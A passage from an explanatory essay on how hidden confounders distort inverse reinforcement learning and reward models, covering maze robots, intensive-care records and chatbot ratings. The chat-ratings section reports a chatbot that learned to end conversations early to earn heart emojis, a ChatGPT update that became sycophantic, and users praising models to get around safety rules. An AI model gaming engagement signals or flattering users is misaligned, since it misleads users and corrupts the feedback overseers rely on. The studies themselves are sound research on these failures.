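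Tagor and colleagues compared four ordinary methods with causal versions of each. Two of the causal versions, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, were new. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the wind or tremors changed.

| Maze | Expert | Best older causal method | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0 |
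| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The causal methods clearly did better in the first three mazes. In the last one, even the expert nearly always failed, and the differences between the methods were too small to rank them.

During training, before the wind or tremors changed, the compass was still a useful guide, so the ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones and sometimes appeared better. Testing a machine under the conditions in which it learned would therefore not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a video recommender could predict a user's viewing accurately all winter by picking up signs of boredom, then misjudge her once her circumstances improve.

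The ordinary methods' scores of zero also depend on how badly the wind disturbed the compass. When the researchers reduced the disturbance to 15% of its original strength, three of the four ordinary methods reached the goal about 80% of the time in the medium maze, close to the causal methods. At 50%, two of those three fell to zero. Leaving out a slightly unreliable clue can hurt performance more than it helps, so an analyst has to judge how much conditions are likely to change.

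The earlier guarantee doesn't strictly cover these mazes, because the machine receives no measurement of which way the body is facing. Tagor and colleagues rely on the remaining measurements to make up for most of that missing information. They also assume that a hidden influence fades within a few steps, which cuts the time needed to select the inputs from about four hours to a few seconds. This is reasonable for gusts of wind, but it fails for lasting influences such as a persistent hidden goal, as they acknowledge, or loneliness that lasts all winter.

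### Matching someone without learning what she values

These methods don't identify people's values. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if the reward function is unknown, the recorded behaviour and the causal diagram can't determine what reward any policy would yield. In the tail light example, the footage would be the same whether α were 1 or 1,000. The analyst assumes that α is positive, but the footage would also be the same if α were negative, in which case the driver would be making the worst possible choice every time.

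Causal imitation learning gets around this by assuming that the demonstrator performs well enough to be worth matching. That is reasonable for an experienced driver, but it is a much bigger assumption about someone watching videos at 3 a.m., because the observer is trying to find out whether the viewing is good for her.

Even where the assumption holds, a system can match someone's choices without understanding the reasons for them. Suppose a system could see which evenings were bad for the viewer of the comforting show, and put the show on as often as she does on each kind of evening. It would match her choices perfectly, but it couldn't distinguish loving the show from merely finding it soothing, and nothing would lead it to help her have fewer bad evenings. The limitation is especially clear in Causal SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to every recorded step by the expert and 0 to every step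 the machine takes itself, so the reward marks what the expert did but contains no information about why.

Getting the causal diagram right is a further obstacle. Tagor and colleagues note that a missing arrow can lead the machine to use the wrong inputs, and that learning the diagram from data is still an open problem. An engineer can draw most of the arrows for a car from physics, but researchers often disagree about the arrows for human behaviour. The studies of AI companions, for example, couldn't determine how far loneliness leads to use and how far use leads to loneliness. These diagrams can't contain loops, so an analyst would have to spread the two effects over time, with Monday's loneliness affecting Tuesday's use and Tuesday's use affecting Wednesday's loneliness. The analyst would also have to know which of those arrows exist.

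Bareinboim and colleagues answer part of this objection well by pointing out that every standard method already relies on a causal model, usually an unstated one. An engineer who runs ordinary IRL on drone footage has in effect assumed a causal diagram with no tail light in it. Drawing the diagram at least lets other people point out what is missing. Shao and colleagues show that an analyst can do without a detailed diagram, but only by making stronger assumptions about the disturbance.

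The modest aim is also partly deliberate. Since behaviour alone can't reveal the reward function, matching a competent person may be the most anyone can promise, and for driving that is often enough. Where it isn't, the analyst can add outside knowledge about the reward, as in the example of the random driver, or report a range. Both are better than a single confident number, but adding outside knowledge requires someone to know part of the answer already.

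There is still little evidence that these methods work in practice. Bareinboim co-wrote all of these papers except the one by Shao and colleagues, and both groups tested their methods mainly on tasks whose rewards and hidden causes they designed themselves. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for people.

Another option is to involve the expert during training. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research in which the expert could tell the machine what she would do in situations it had reached, which helped deal with hidden causes. They set this aside because an expert often isn't available to answer. A motorist filmed by a drone years ago isn't, but a chatbot's user is already in a conversation and could say what she is responding to.

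## Intensive care: inferring what clinicians aim for from whom they treat

An intensive-care doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can see how the patient looks, and may have heard from a nurse that he got worse overnight. The hospital's database may not record either fact, yet researchers use such databases to infer what doctors are trying to achieve, including how they weigh survival against the burden of treatment. This problem is similar to the one in the missing tail light example, except that nobody can list everything a doctor notices.

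### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors tend to treat the patients who are most likely to die, so treatment and death are correlated in the records even when the treatment saves lives. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026) gives disease severity as an example of such a reason.

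Suppose an intensive-care unit admits 100 severe patients and 100 mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both severity groups. But 33% of treated patients die, compared with 20% of untreated ones, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe and only 20 of the 100 untreated ones were. If treated and untreated patients differ only in severity, 45 of the unit's 200 patients would die if it treated everyone, and 70 would die if it treated no one.

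In practice, severity is a matter of degree, and researchers adjust for it with a score that predicts each patient's risk of death. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of patients on ventilators to find out how accurate the score has to be. In some simulations, the treatment multiplied a patient's odds of death by 0.6, which cut the median patient's risk from 35% to 24%. Without adjustment, the treatment appeared useless when high-risk patients were twice as likely as low-risk ones to receive it. When they were more than five times as likely, it appeared to multiply the odds of death by 1.6.

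A score's accuracy here is the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With an accuracy of 0.70, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found significant harm from a treatment that did nothing, even under the milder confounding. With 10,000 patients, nearly all did, because a larger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain. An accuracy of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent this. But when Sjoding and colleagues simulated a population in which doctors could predict deaths fairly well, large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85, because the record has to contain more information when doctors are better at spotting danger.

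### Doctors who seem not to care

Suppose an analyst fits the choice formula to the 200 patients without knowing who was severe, and assumes that doctors give survival some weight *w*. In the pooled record, treated patients survive 13 percentage points less often than untreated ones. The doctors treated exactly half of the patients, so the log odds of treating are ln(100/100), or 0. The formula then requires

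−0.13*w* = 0,

which makes *w* zero, as if the doctors didn't care whether their patients lived. If the analyst insists that they do care, they seem to have chosen the worse option for half of their patients.

The estimate of *w* can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a second unit treats each kind of patient at the same rates and with the same results, but admits 300 severe patients and 100 mild ones. It treats 260 patients, of whom 97 die, and leaves 140 untreated, of whom 44 die. Treatment appears to lower survival by 5.9 percentage points, yet the doctors choose it for 65% of patients, so *w* comes out at −10.5 and the doctors appear to want their patients to die. An analyst who rejected this conclusion could add a preference for treatment itself to the reward function, but many combinations of that preference and *w* would then fit equally well.

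Recording severity gives a sensible answer. If *c* is the burden of treatment, the severe and mild patients give

0.20*w* − *c* = ln(80/20) = 1.39

0.05*w* − *c* = ln(20/80) = −1.39,

so *w* is 18.5 and *c* is 2.3 in both units. The doctors value survival, and they tend to treat when they expect treatment to lower the risk of death by more than *c*/*w*, or 12.5 points.

### How much would have to be missing?

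Analysts often don't know which variable the record lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require them to know. In its example, doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The data fit equally well if the doctors are always right and the record is incomplete.

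Benac and colleagues assume the doctors act close to optimally. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' actions appear optimal. Unlike the imitation backdoor condition, this method requires no causal diagram.

Their algorithm doesn't reconstruct the missing observations. It gives each patient *n* a set of numbers, *z*_n, to stand in for whatever is missing, and tries to keep them small. In outline, it has to

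minimise the sum of |*z*_n| over all patients, while keeping the mismatch between recorded and optimal actions below a chosen limit.

The numbers act as bonuses and penalties on particular actions in particular conditions, such as a bonus for giving fluids when blood pressure is around a certain level. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs ordinary IRL on the recorded observations. This produces one reward function for all patients and a "critic", which estimates the long-run value of each action.
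2. It freezes the reward function, so that any further improvement has to come from somewhere else.
3. It places reference points among the recorded observations. Each patient gets an adjustment for every action at every point, initially zero, which matters most when the patient's condition is close to that point.
4. It changes the adjustments to make the recorded actions look more nearly optimal, and charges a penalty for their total size, so most of them stay near zero. The critic and the reference points can change too, but a second penalty holds the critic to its original estimates for a patient without adjustments.
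5. It adds up the absolute adjustments for each patient and averages the totals.

The adjustments enter the reward at a fixed scale. Otherwise the algorithm could make them tiny and multiply them by a very large number, and their size would mean nothing.

The first tests used simulated travellers crossing a square. At the centre, they turned left or right depending on a signal that was hidden from the algorithm. Ordinary IRL matched 68% of their choices there. The adjustments, which averaged 1.2 in size, raised this to nearly 100%. The average size was 1.1 when one signal controlled two turns and 2.7 when each turn had its own signal. The size therefore reflected how much information was missing, not how many choices it affected.

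Benac and colleagues then used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, with a monthly decision on whether to give chemotherapy, and hid different parts of the patient's condition. Finally, they used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and selected 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table gives the share of actions that each method matched.

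| Data | What the algorithm could see | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | All but one tissue measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Tumour | Two tissue measurements and time | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Tumour | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
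| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

In both datasets, the adjustments shrank as the algorithm had more of the relevant information. Adding weak predictors to the intensive-care data hardly changed their size, as expected if it measures how much relevant information is missing. In the tumour simulation, the largest adjustments also clustered around the months in which ordinary IRL did worst.

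The rise in matching from 63% to 89% is much less informative, because the algorithm fits its numbers to the same decisions it then matches. With 30 reference points and four possible actions, it can adjust 120 numbers for each patient, but the average stay contains only about 60 hourly decisions. The penalty limits this fitting, but the improvement still doesn't show that the doctors were responding to something real.

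### Reading a small or a large answer

Benac and colleagues suggest collecting better data or being more cautious if the answer is large, and being more confident in using the data to evaluate treatment policies if it is small. Both suggestions need qualifying.

A small answer means that little hidden information is enough to explain the doctors' choices, but that information can still have a large effect on outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but ten of them have an internal bleed that only the doctor at the bedside can detect. She gives those ten a drug, and seven die. Of the other 990, ten die. The drug looks deadly, though it may have saved the three treated patients who survived. Only the ten treated patients need adjustments to explain their treatment, so the average adjustment over all 1,000 is small.

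Large adjustments imply that the record is missing a lot only if the doctors choose near-optimal treatments and share the same goals. Suppose one doctor usually gives fluids to patients with low blood pressure, while her colleague usually gives them the drug. The adjustments would then reflect which doctor was on duty, and they could be large even if the record contained everything relevant about the patients.

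Benac and colleagues' experiments can't show how the method behaves with a careless expert and a complete record, because every simulated expert was competent and had information that the algorithm lacked. The figure of 5.63 also depends on technical settings, including the assumption about how reliably doctors pick the better action, so it can't be called large or small on its own. Comparisons within one dataset are safer. They can suggest which variables are worth collecting, and in which conditions doctors are responding to something the database lacks.

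### How far a wrong model can move the reward

Missing observations are one of several problems that can cause errors in IRL. Steinhardt and Evans group these problems by whether the observer is wrong about the person's available actions, information or plans. The choice-set misspecification in the example of Ana and TikTok is a mistake about available actions.

The doctors knew more than the record showed, but people can also know less than an observer assumes. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who thinks she knew may wrongly infer that she wanted a walk.

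It is hard to infer what someone values when the record ends before their plan reaches its goal. In Benac and colleagues' data, each record covers one stay in intensive care, so a doctor who accepted a slower recovery to spare her patient a disability a year later would seem to value slow recovery. Longer records don't necessarily solve this. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies her goal but gets a few details wrong may be less accurate, so choosing the system that predicts best can give the wrong account of what she values.

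In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model in which people always choose the best action tolerates none. But the choice formula, extended to sequences of decisions, still identifies the best course of action if people choose the best action more often than any other in every recorded situation, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

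Hidden information can break that condition. In the blood-pressure example, suppose that wrongly giving A does 1 unit of harm and wrongly giving B does 10. For someone who can't measure blood pressure, always giving A is then much safer, because it does 0.75 units of harm per patient on average, compared with 2.5 for always giving B. But the recorded doctors chose B three times out of four, so the formula favours B.

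Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to measure how wrong the inferred reward function can be. Let *g* be the way a person's reward function really produces behaviour, and *f* the analyst's model of it. The analyst picks the reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if *f* were correct. The model is robust to within ε if

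*f*(*R*_inferred) = *g*(*R*_true) always implies *d*(*R*_inferred, *R*_true) ≤ ε.

The distance *d* is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the analyst is even slightly wrong about either what each action leads to or the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards. They also show that small changes in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking under the choice formula and any other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function.

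These are worst-case results, and some of the cases are unusual. In the proof of the third result, the two people with opposite rankings behave almost identically because they care very little either way. The other proofs rely on reward functions that an analyst might reasonably exclude, for instance by considering only functions with a weight on survival and a burden of treatment. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions could help, as long as the true reward function satisfies them.

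Confounding by indication can arise in ordinary cases. Leaving out severity made treatment appear to lower survival, a large error about its effect. With one of the simplest possible reward functions, the inferred weight on survival then fell from 18.5 to zero in one unit and below zero in the other.

### Hidden information, mistakes and unusual goals

If two patients have the same record and only one receives treatment, the doctor may have noticed a difference between them, made a mistake, or wanted something different for each. Methods for analysing behaviour tend to assume one of these explanations. Ordinary IRL treats unexplained choices as random mistakes, while Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and look for information missing from the record.

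*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes the opposite approach to competence. Its framework lets an analyst fix some features of a decision-maker, such as her goal, and estimate others from her behaviour, such as how optimistic her beliefs are or how flexibly she decides. This is useful when the analyst knows what doctors are aiming for. But if a doctor was responding to a patient's appearance, the analyst could mistake her knowledge for a bias.

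More behavioural data of the same kind wouldn't settle which account is right. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both a person's reward function and how she makes decisions from a single dataset, even by favouring simple explanations. The accounts also sometimes overlap. If a patient has asked for comfort and not aggressive treatment, an analyst could treat her wishes as an observation missing from the data, or treat comfort as an unusual goal. Benac and colleagues' adjustments change the reward, so they would look the same under both descriptions.

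Outcomes can help separate doctors' knowledge from their mistakes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studies emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A widely used risk score predicts from nine inputs which of these patients need hospital care. The researchers examined whether the doctors' decisions contained any useful information beyond those inputs.

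Their test pairs patients with nearly identical inputs, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs, many times. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions should suit the patients about as well as the real ones. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed to be in hospital. Random swapping would put the right patient in hospital in about 50 pairs. If the doctors chose the right patient in 70, they were almost certainly using information beyond the inputs.

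The doctors' actual decisions suited the patients better than chance could easily explain, so the doctors apparently used information that the score lacked. Some of that information may still have been elsewhere in the hospital's records. Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. The doctors had extra information but also used some of what they knew poorly, so a method that attributes every odd decision to just one of these causes would misjudge them.

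The test assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That is a reasonable approximation when the outcome is whether a patient needed admission, but not when it is survival in intensive care, because the treatment is supposed to affect survival. In the invented unit, treated patients died more often than untreated patients with the same record. This would happen if the doctors treated patients they knew were more severely ill, but also if the treatment was harmful.

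### Asking the clinicians

Doctors could say why they treated someone, but databases seldom record their reasons in a usable form. A guideline for drug research, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (2018), warns that the reason for a prescription may be missing from health records or recorded only in free-text notes that researchers can't access. Insurance and billing data may also contain little information about the preferences of the patient and the prescriber.

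If doctors briefly recorded their reasons at the time, researchers could distinguish cases that look identical in the data. "He looked worse than his numbers" suggests a missing observation, while "she doesn't want a ventilator" reveals a goal. Researchers could code these reasons, add them to the data and run Benac and colleagues' method again. If the average size fell, as it did when they added informative clinical variables, the stated reasons would account for some of the unexplained choices. Researchers could also compare treated and untreated patients whose doctors had recorded the same concerns, which should reduce confounding by indication.

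Mistakes are harder to find this way, because a doctor who has misread a chart will sincerely give the wrong reason. People also don't always know what influenced them. Alur and colleagues mention a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, an influence the judges are unlikely to have written down.

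In such cases, a hospital could seek second opinions by showing several doctors the recorded data for a past patient and asking what they would have done. If they agreed with one another but not with the treating doctor, she may have seen something missing from the record or made a mistake, and her stated reason could help to tell which. If they disagreed among themselves, the cause would more likely be differences in habits, judgement or goals than missing information. This would take up a lot of doctors' time, so the hospital could begin with the conditions in which Benac and colleagues' method needs the largest adjustments.

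## Chat ratings: reward models trained on the questions users bring

Chatbot users write their own questions and then rate the answers, whereas intensive-care doctors treat whoever arrives. Whatever brought someone to the chatbot can therefore affect both the question and the rating. Developers now often add synthetic data when they train chatbots, but human feedback still plays a central role, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

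### From pairs of answers to a reward

To build a reward model, a developer collects prompts, two answers to each prompt, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. The model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(first preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

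This is the choice formula from the earlier examples, written in terms of the gap between two options. A gap of 0 means that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The developer adjusts the network to minimise

the sum over all pairs of −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)),

which is small when the answers that people preferred score well above the ones they rejected.

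The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version.

Only the difference between the two answers' rewards matters, because anything added equally to both cancels out. As with the viewer's bad evenings, the labels therefore can't show how good or bad it is to be the person asking.

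### What experts and laypeople ask

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that answers medical questions. Medical experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they are also more likely to prefer such answers. A user's expertise therefore confounds the relationship between jargon and preference.

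To see what a reward model would learn, suppose 80% of experts and 20% of laypeople prefer a technical answer to a plain one, whatever the topic.

| Question about | Asked by experts | Asked by laypeople | Prefer the technical answer | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare disease | 90 | 10 | 74% | +1.05 |
| A common illness | 10 | 90 | 26% | −1.05 |

The reward model learns to favor technical answers for rare diseases and plain ones for common illnesses, although the topic doesn't affect anyone's preference. The figures are accurate for the people who currently ask each question. But the chatbot will, for example, give a technical answer to a layperson who has just learned that she has a rare disease, though people like her prefer the plain one four times out of five.

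Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which a developer can treat the recorded preferences as the effect of the answers:

- Each label records what that person would choose when shown that prompt and those two answers (consistency).
- The prompts and answers people see are unrelated to what they would prefer (no unobserved confounding).
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity).

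If all three conditions hold, the share of people who preferred an answer among those who saw the pair equals the share who would prefer it if everyone saw the pair. The medical example violates the second condition. If the developer knows who is an expert, she can compare people separately among experts and non-experts, but then every combination has to appear in both groups.

Taken literally, the third condition is impossible to meet, because nobody will ever see most of the texts a chatbot could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features, such as truthfulness and length, determine how people rate an answer. The data then need to include every combination of features, not every text. Even this can be hard. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so the data may include few answers that are both.

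### When two qualities rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are rare, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to decide which answer in each pair won. They trained the reward model on the texts and the winners, but not the scores.

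They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In some sets, the more truthful answer in a pair usually also followed instructions better. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The last column of the table estimates how often the two qualities conflict in training, using a formula from the paper that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

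| Correlation in training | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs | Training pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

When one answer is better on both qualities, the reward model picks it however it weighs the two. The model can learn the right weights only from pairs in which each answer is better on one quality, and a high correlation between the qualities leaves few such pairs. On shifted pairs, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 nearly halved the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. On matching pairs, accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would hardly notice the problem.

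The problem is realistic, since these two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback. It is less fundamental than hidden context because more data would help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that with unlimited data the model could still learn the right weights, as long as some conflicts remained.

### Helpful aims and harmful prompts

A formula produced the labels in that experiment, so nobody's circumstances affected them. For their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic with two parts. In one, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels favour the less harmful one. People's aims therefore determined both the kind of prompt they wrote and the standard for judging the answers.

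Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels to this dataset, so that each pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how closely aims and prompts went together. They defined

ρ = P(the type of prompt matches the user's aim).

At ρ = 1, as in the original data, users who care about helpfulness see only requests for assistance, and users who care about harmlessness see only provocations. At ρ = 0.5, a user's aim is unrelated to the type of prompt they see. The researchers made six training sets of 30,000 examples, with ρ from 0.5 to 1, and compared three designs, all of which received the user's aim but not the type of prompt.

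The base design feeds the aim into a single network along with the text. The multihead design has two small networks called heads, one for each aim. It first summarises the text without using the aim, then passes the summary to the head for that aim.

The adversarial design adds a third network to the multihead one. This network tries to guess the user's aim from the summary, while training pushes the summary to make the guess fail. In outline, the system minimises

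error in predicting preferences − λ × error in guessing the aim,

while the guessing network tries to make its own error as small as possible. The purpose is to stop the summary from recording whether a prompt looks like a request or a provocation, except where that affects preferences.

The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a person who cares about helpfulness judging answers to a provocation. The last column instead gives the adversarial design's accuracy on matched cases.

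| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Adversarial, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, every design scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial design did slightly worse than the others. Changing the architecture could not help much, because the training data contained no example of a person with one aim judging the other kind of prompt.

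When just one training example in ten was mismatched, the adversarial design gained 5.4 points, more than half of its gain from full mixing. Its advantage over the multihead design was largest at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, at about 2.7 points, and was less than one point at 0.5. Accuracy on matched cases was highest when aims and prompts were most closely tied, so the training data that generalised worst would have scored highest on an ordinary test, as with the robot that relied on its compass.

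Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that the experiment has limits. They simulated the confounding, and they told every model what the user wanted, which a real developer seldom knows. Because the models had the user's aim, it was no longer an unobserved confounder, and the experiment measures only the damage from missing combinations of aim and prompt. It doesn't measure the bias from an unrecorded aim, which the medical example suggests would do further damage. The mismatched labels are also artificial, so they may differ from what real people would have chosen.

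### A goodbye that earns hearts

Both examples involve confounding, not reverse causation. Expertise leads a user to ask about rare diseases and to like technical answers, but liking the answer doesn't lead her to ask the question. In reverse causation, the user's satisfaction would affect the kind of answer she gets, and the reward model would then treat that kind of answer as the cause of her satisfaction.

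In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, often when a conversation was ending well. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Good conversations led to friendly farewells, but the reward model learned to score farewells as if they caused the hearts.

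The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. As the weight increased, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version with a weight of 0. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was a farewell, and the version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye several times in a row.

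A single rating differs from a comparison because nothing cancels. In simplified form,

P(heart) = σ(*r*(answer) + *k*(situation)),

where *k* is high when a user is about to leave happy. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. All four shared the same situation, so *k* should not have affected which one won. But a farewell is a sign of the situation that the chatbot can produce at any time. The reward model did receive up to ten earlier turns, so it could have learned that farewells suit only conversations that are ending. Perhaps the data contained too few farewells in mid-conversation for it to learn this, which would be another case of missing combinations.

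The user's decision to leave could also count as a confounder, since it leads to both the farewell and the heart. Whether that label fits depends on how finely the observer divides up time, as with the evening's pain scores.

In a randomised test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the version whose training ignored them, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, regardless of what hearts measure.

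### Do users' situations affect their ratings?

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This suggests that what people want from a conversation affects how they react to it, but Han and colleagues classified the conversations by their content and didn't ask users about their lives. There is little direct evidence on this question.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in users' replies to chatbot answers in two collections of real chats: LMSYS, where people mostly test models, and WildChat, where they mostly use them for everyday tasks. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from people trying to get around a model's safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage it to carry out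 harmful tasks.

This resembles the helpful and harmless experiment, but outside the laboratory, since one aim shaped both the prompt and the feedback. The praise was also partly an attempt to influence the next answer, which adds another way to misread a rating. However, the differences in toxicity were small, and a language model identified the praise. When the researchers checked the model against conversations they had labelled in full, it correctly classified only about 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither.

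Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for those with "disempowerment potential". Such conversations could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against her own values. Users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. In many of them, users had asked for the verdict they received, for example that a partner was abusive.

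Someone who arrives hurt and angry may write a question that invites this verdict, and may also be pleased to get it. But the same answer might please anyone. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because Sharma and colleagues had no record of how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate conversations are also self-selected. Users of a chat tool for programmers rated only about 0.6% of the turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

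The timing of a rating may matter too, because a rating given straight after an answer comes before most of the answer's consequences. Conversations in which users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values had below-average ratings, and these users often expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false.

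In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed or whose ratings were responsible.

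Reward models don't always reproduce the pattern in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This selection didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

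None of these studies measured users' circumstances separately from the chat and then compared how people in different circumstances rated the same answers. A developer could do this by asking a random sample of users why they came, then showing them two answers to compare.

### Assigning prompts at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and answers to a representative group of people as the gold standard. In the medical example, experts and laypeople would then judge equal numbers of questions about each topic. Half of all raters would prefer the technical answer whether the question was about a rare disease or a common illness, so the false effect of topic would disappear. But the fitted gap would be zero for both topics, which means the reward model would score the two answers equally. To choose between them, the developer would still have to know whether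 an expert or a layperson is asking.

It also means people judge answers to questions they never had. A healthy rater can say which explanation of a rare disease is clearer, but not which one she would want if she had just been diagnosed with it. As with painkillers, a judgement is informative partly because the person making it is in the relevant situation.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random assignment could make this problem worse by giving people more questions they have never thought about.

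Removing inconsistent raters could also discard preferences that depend on the rater's state, such as wanting a painkiller only when in pain. Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that developers interpret context-dependent preferences with caution and discard only answers with no real preference behind them. But developers can't tell these two kinds of answer apart by repeating a question unless they also know what changed in between.

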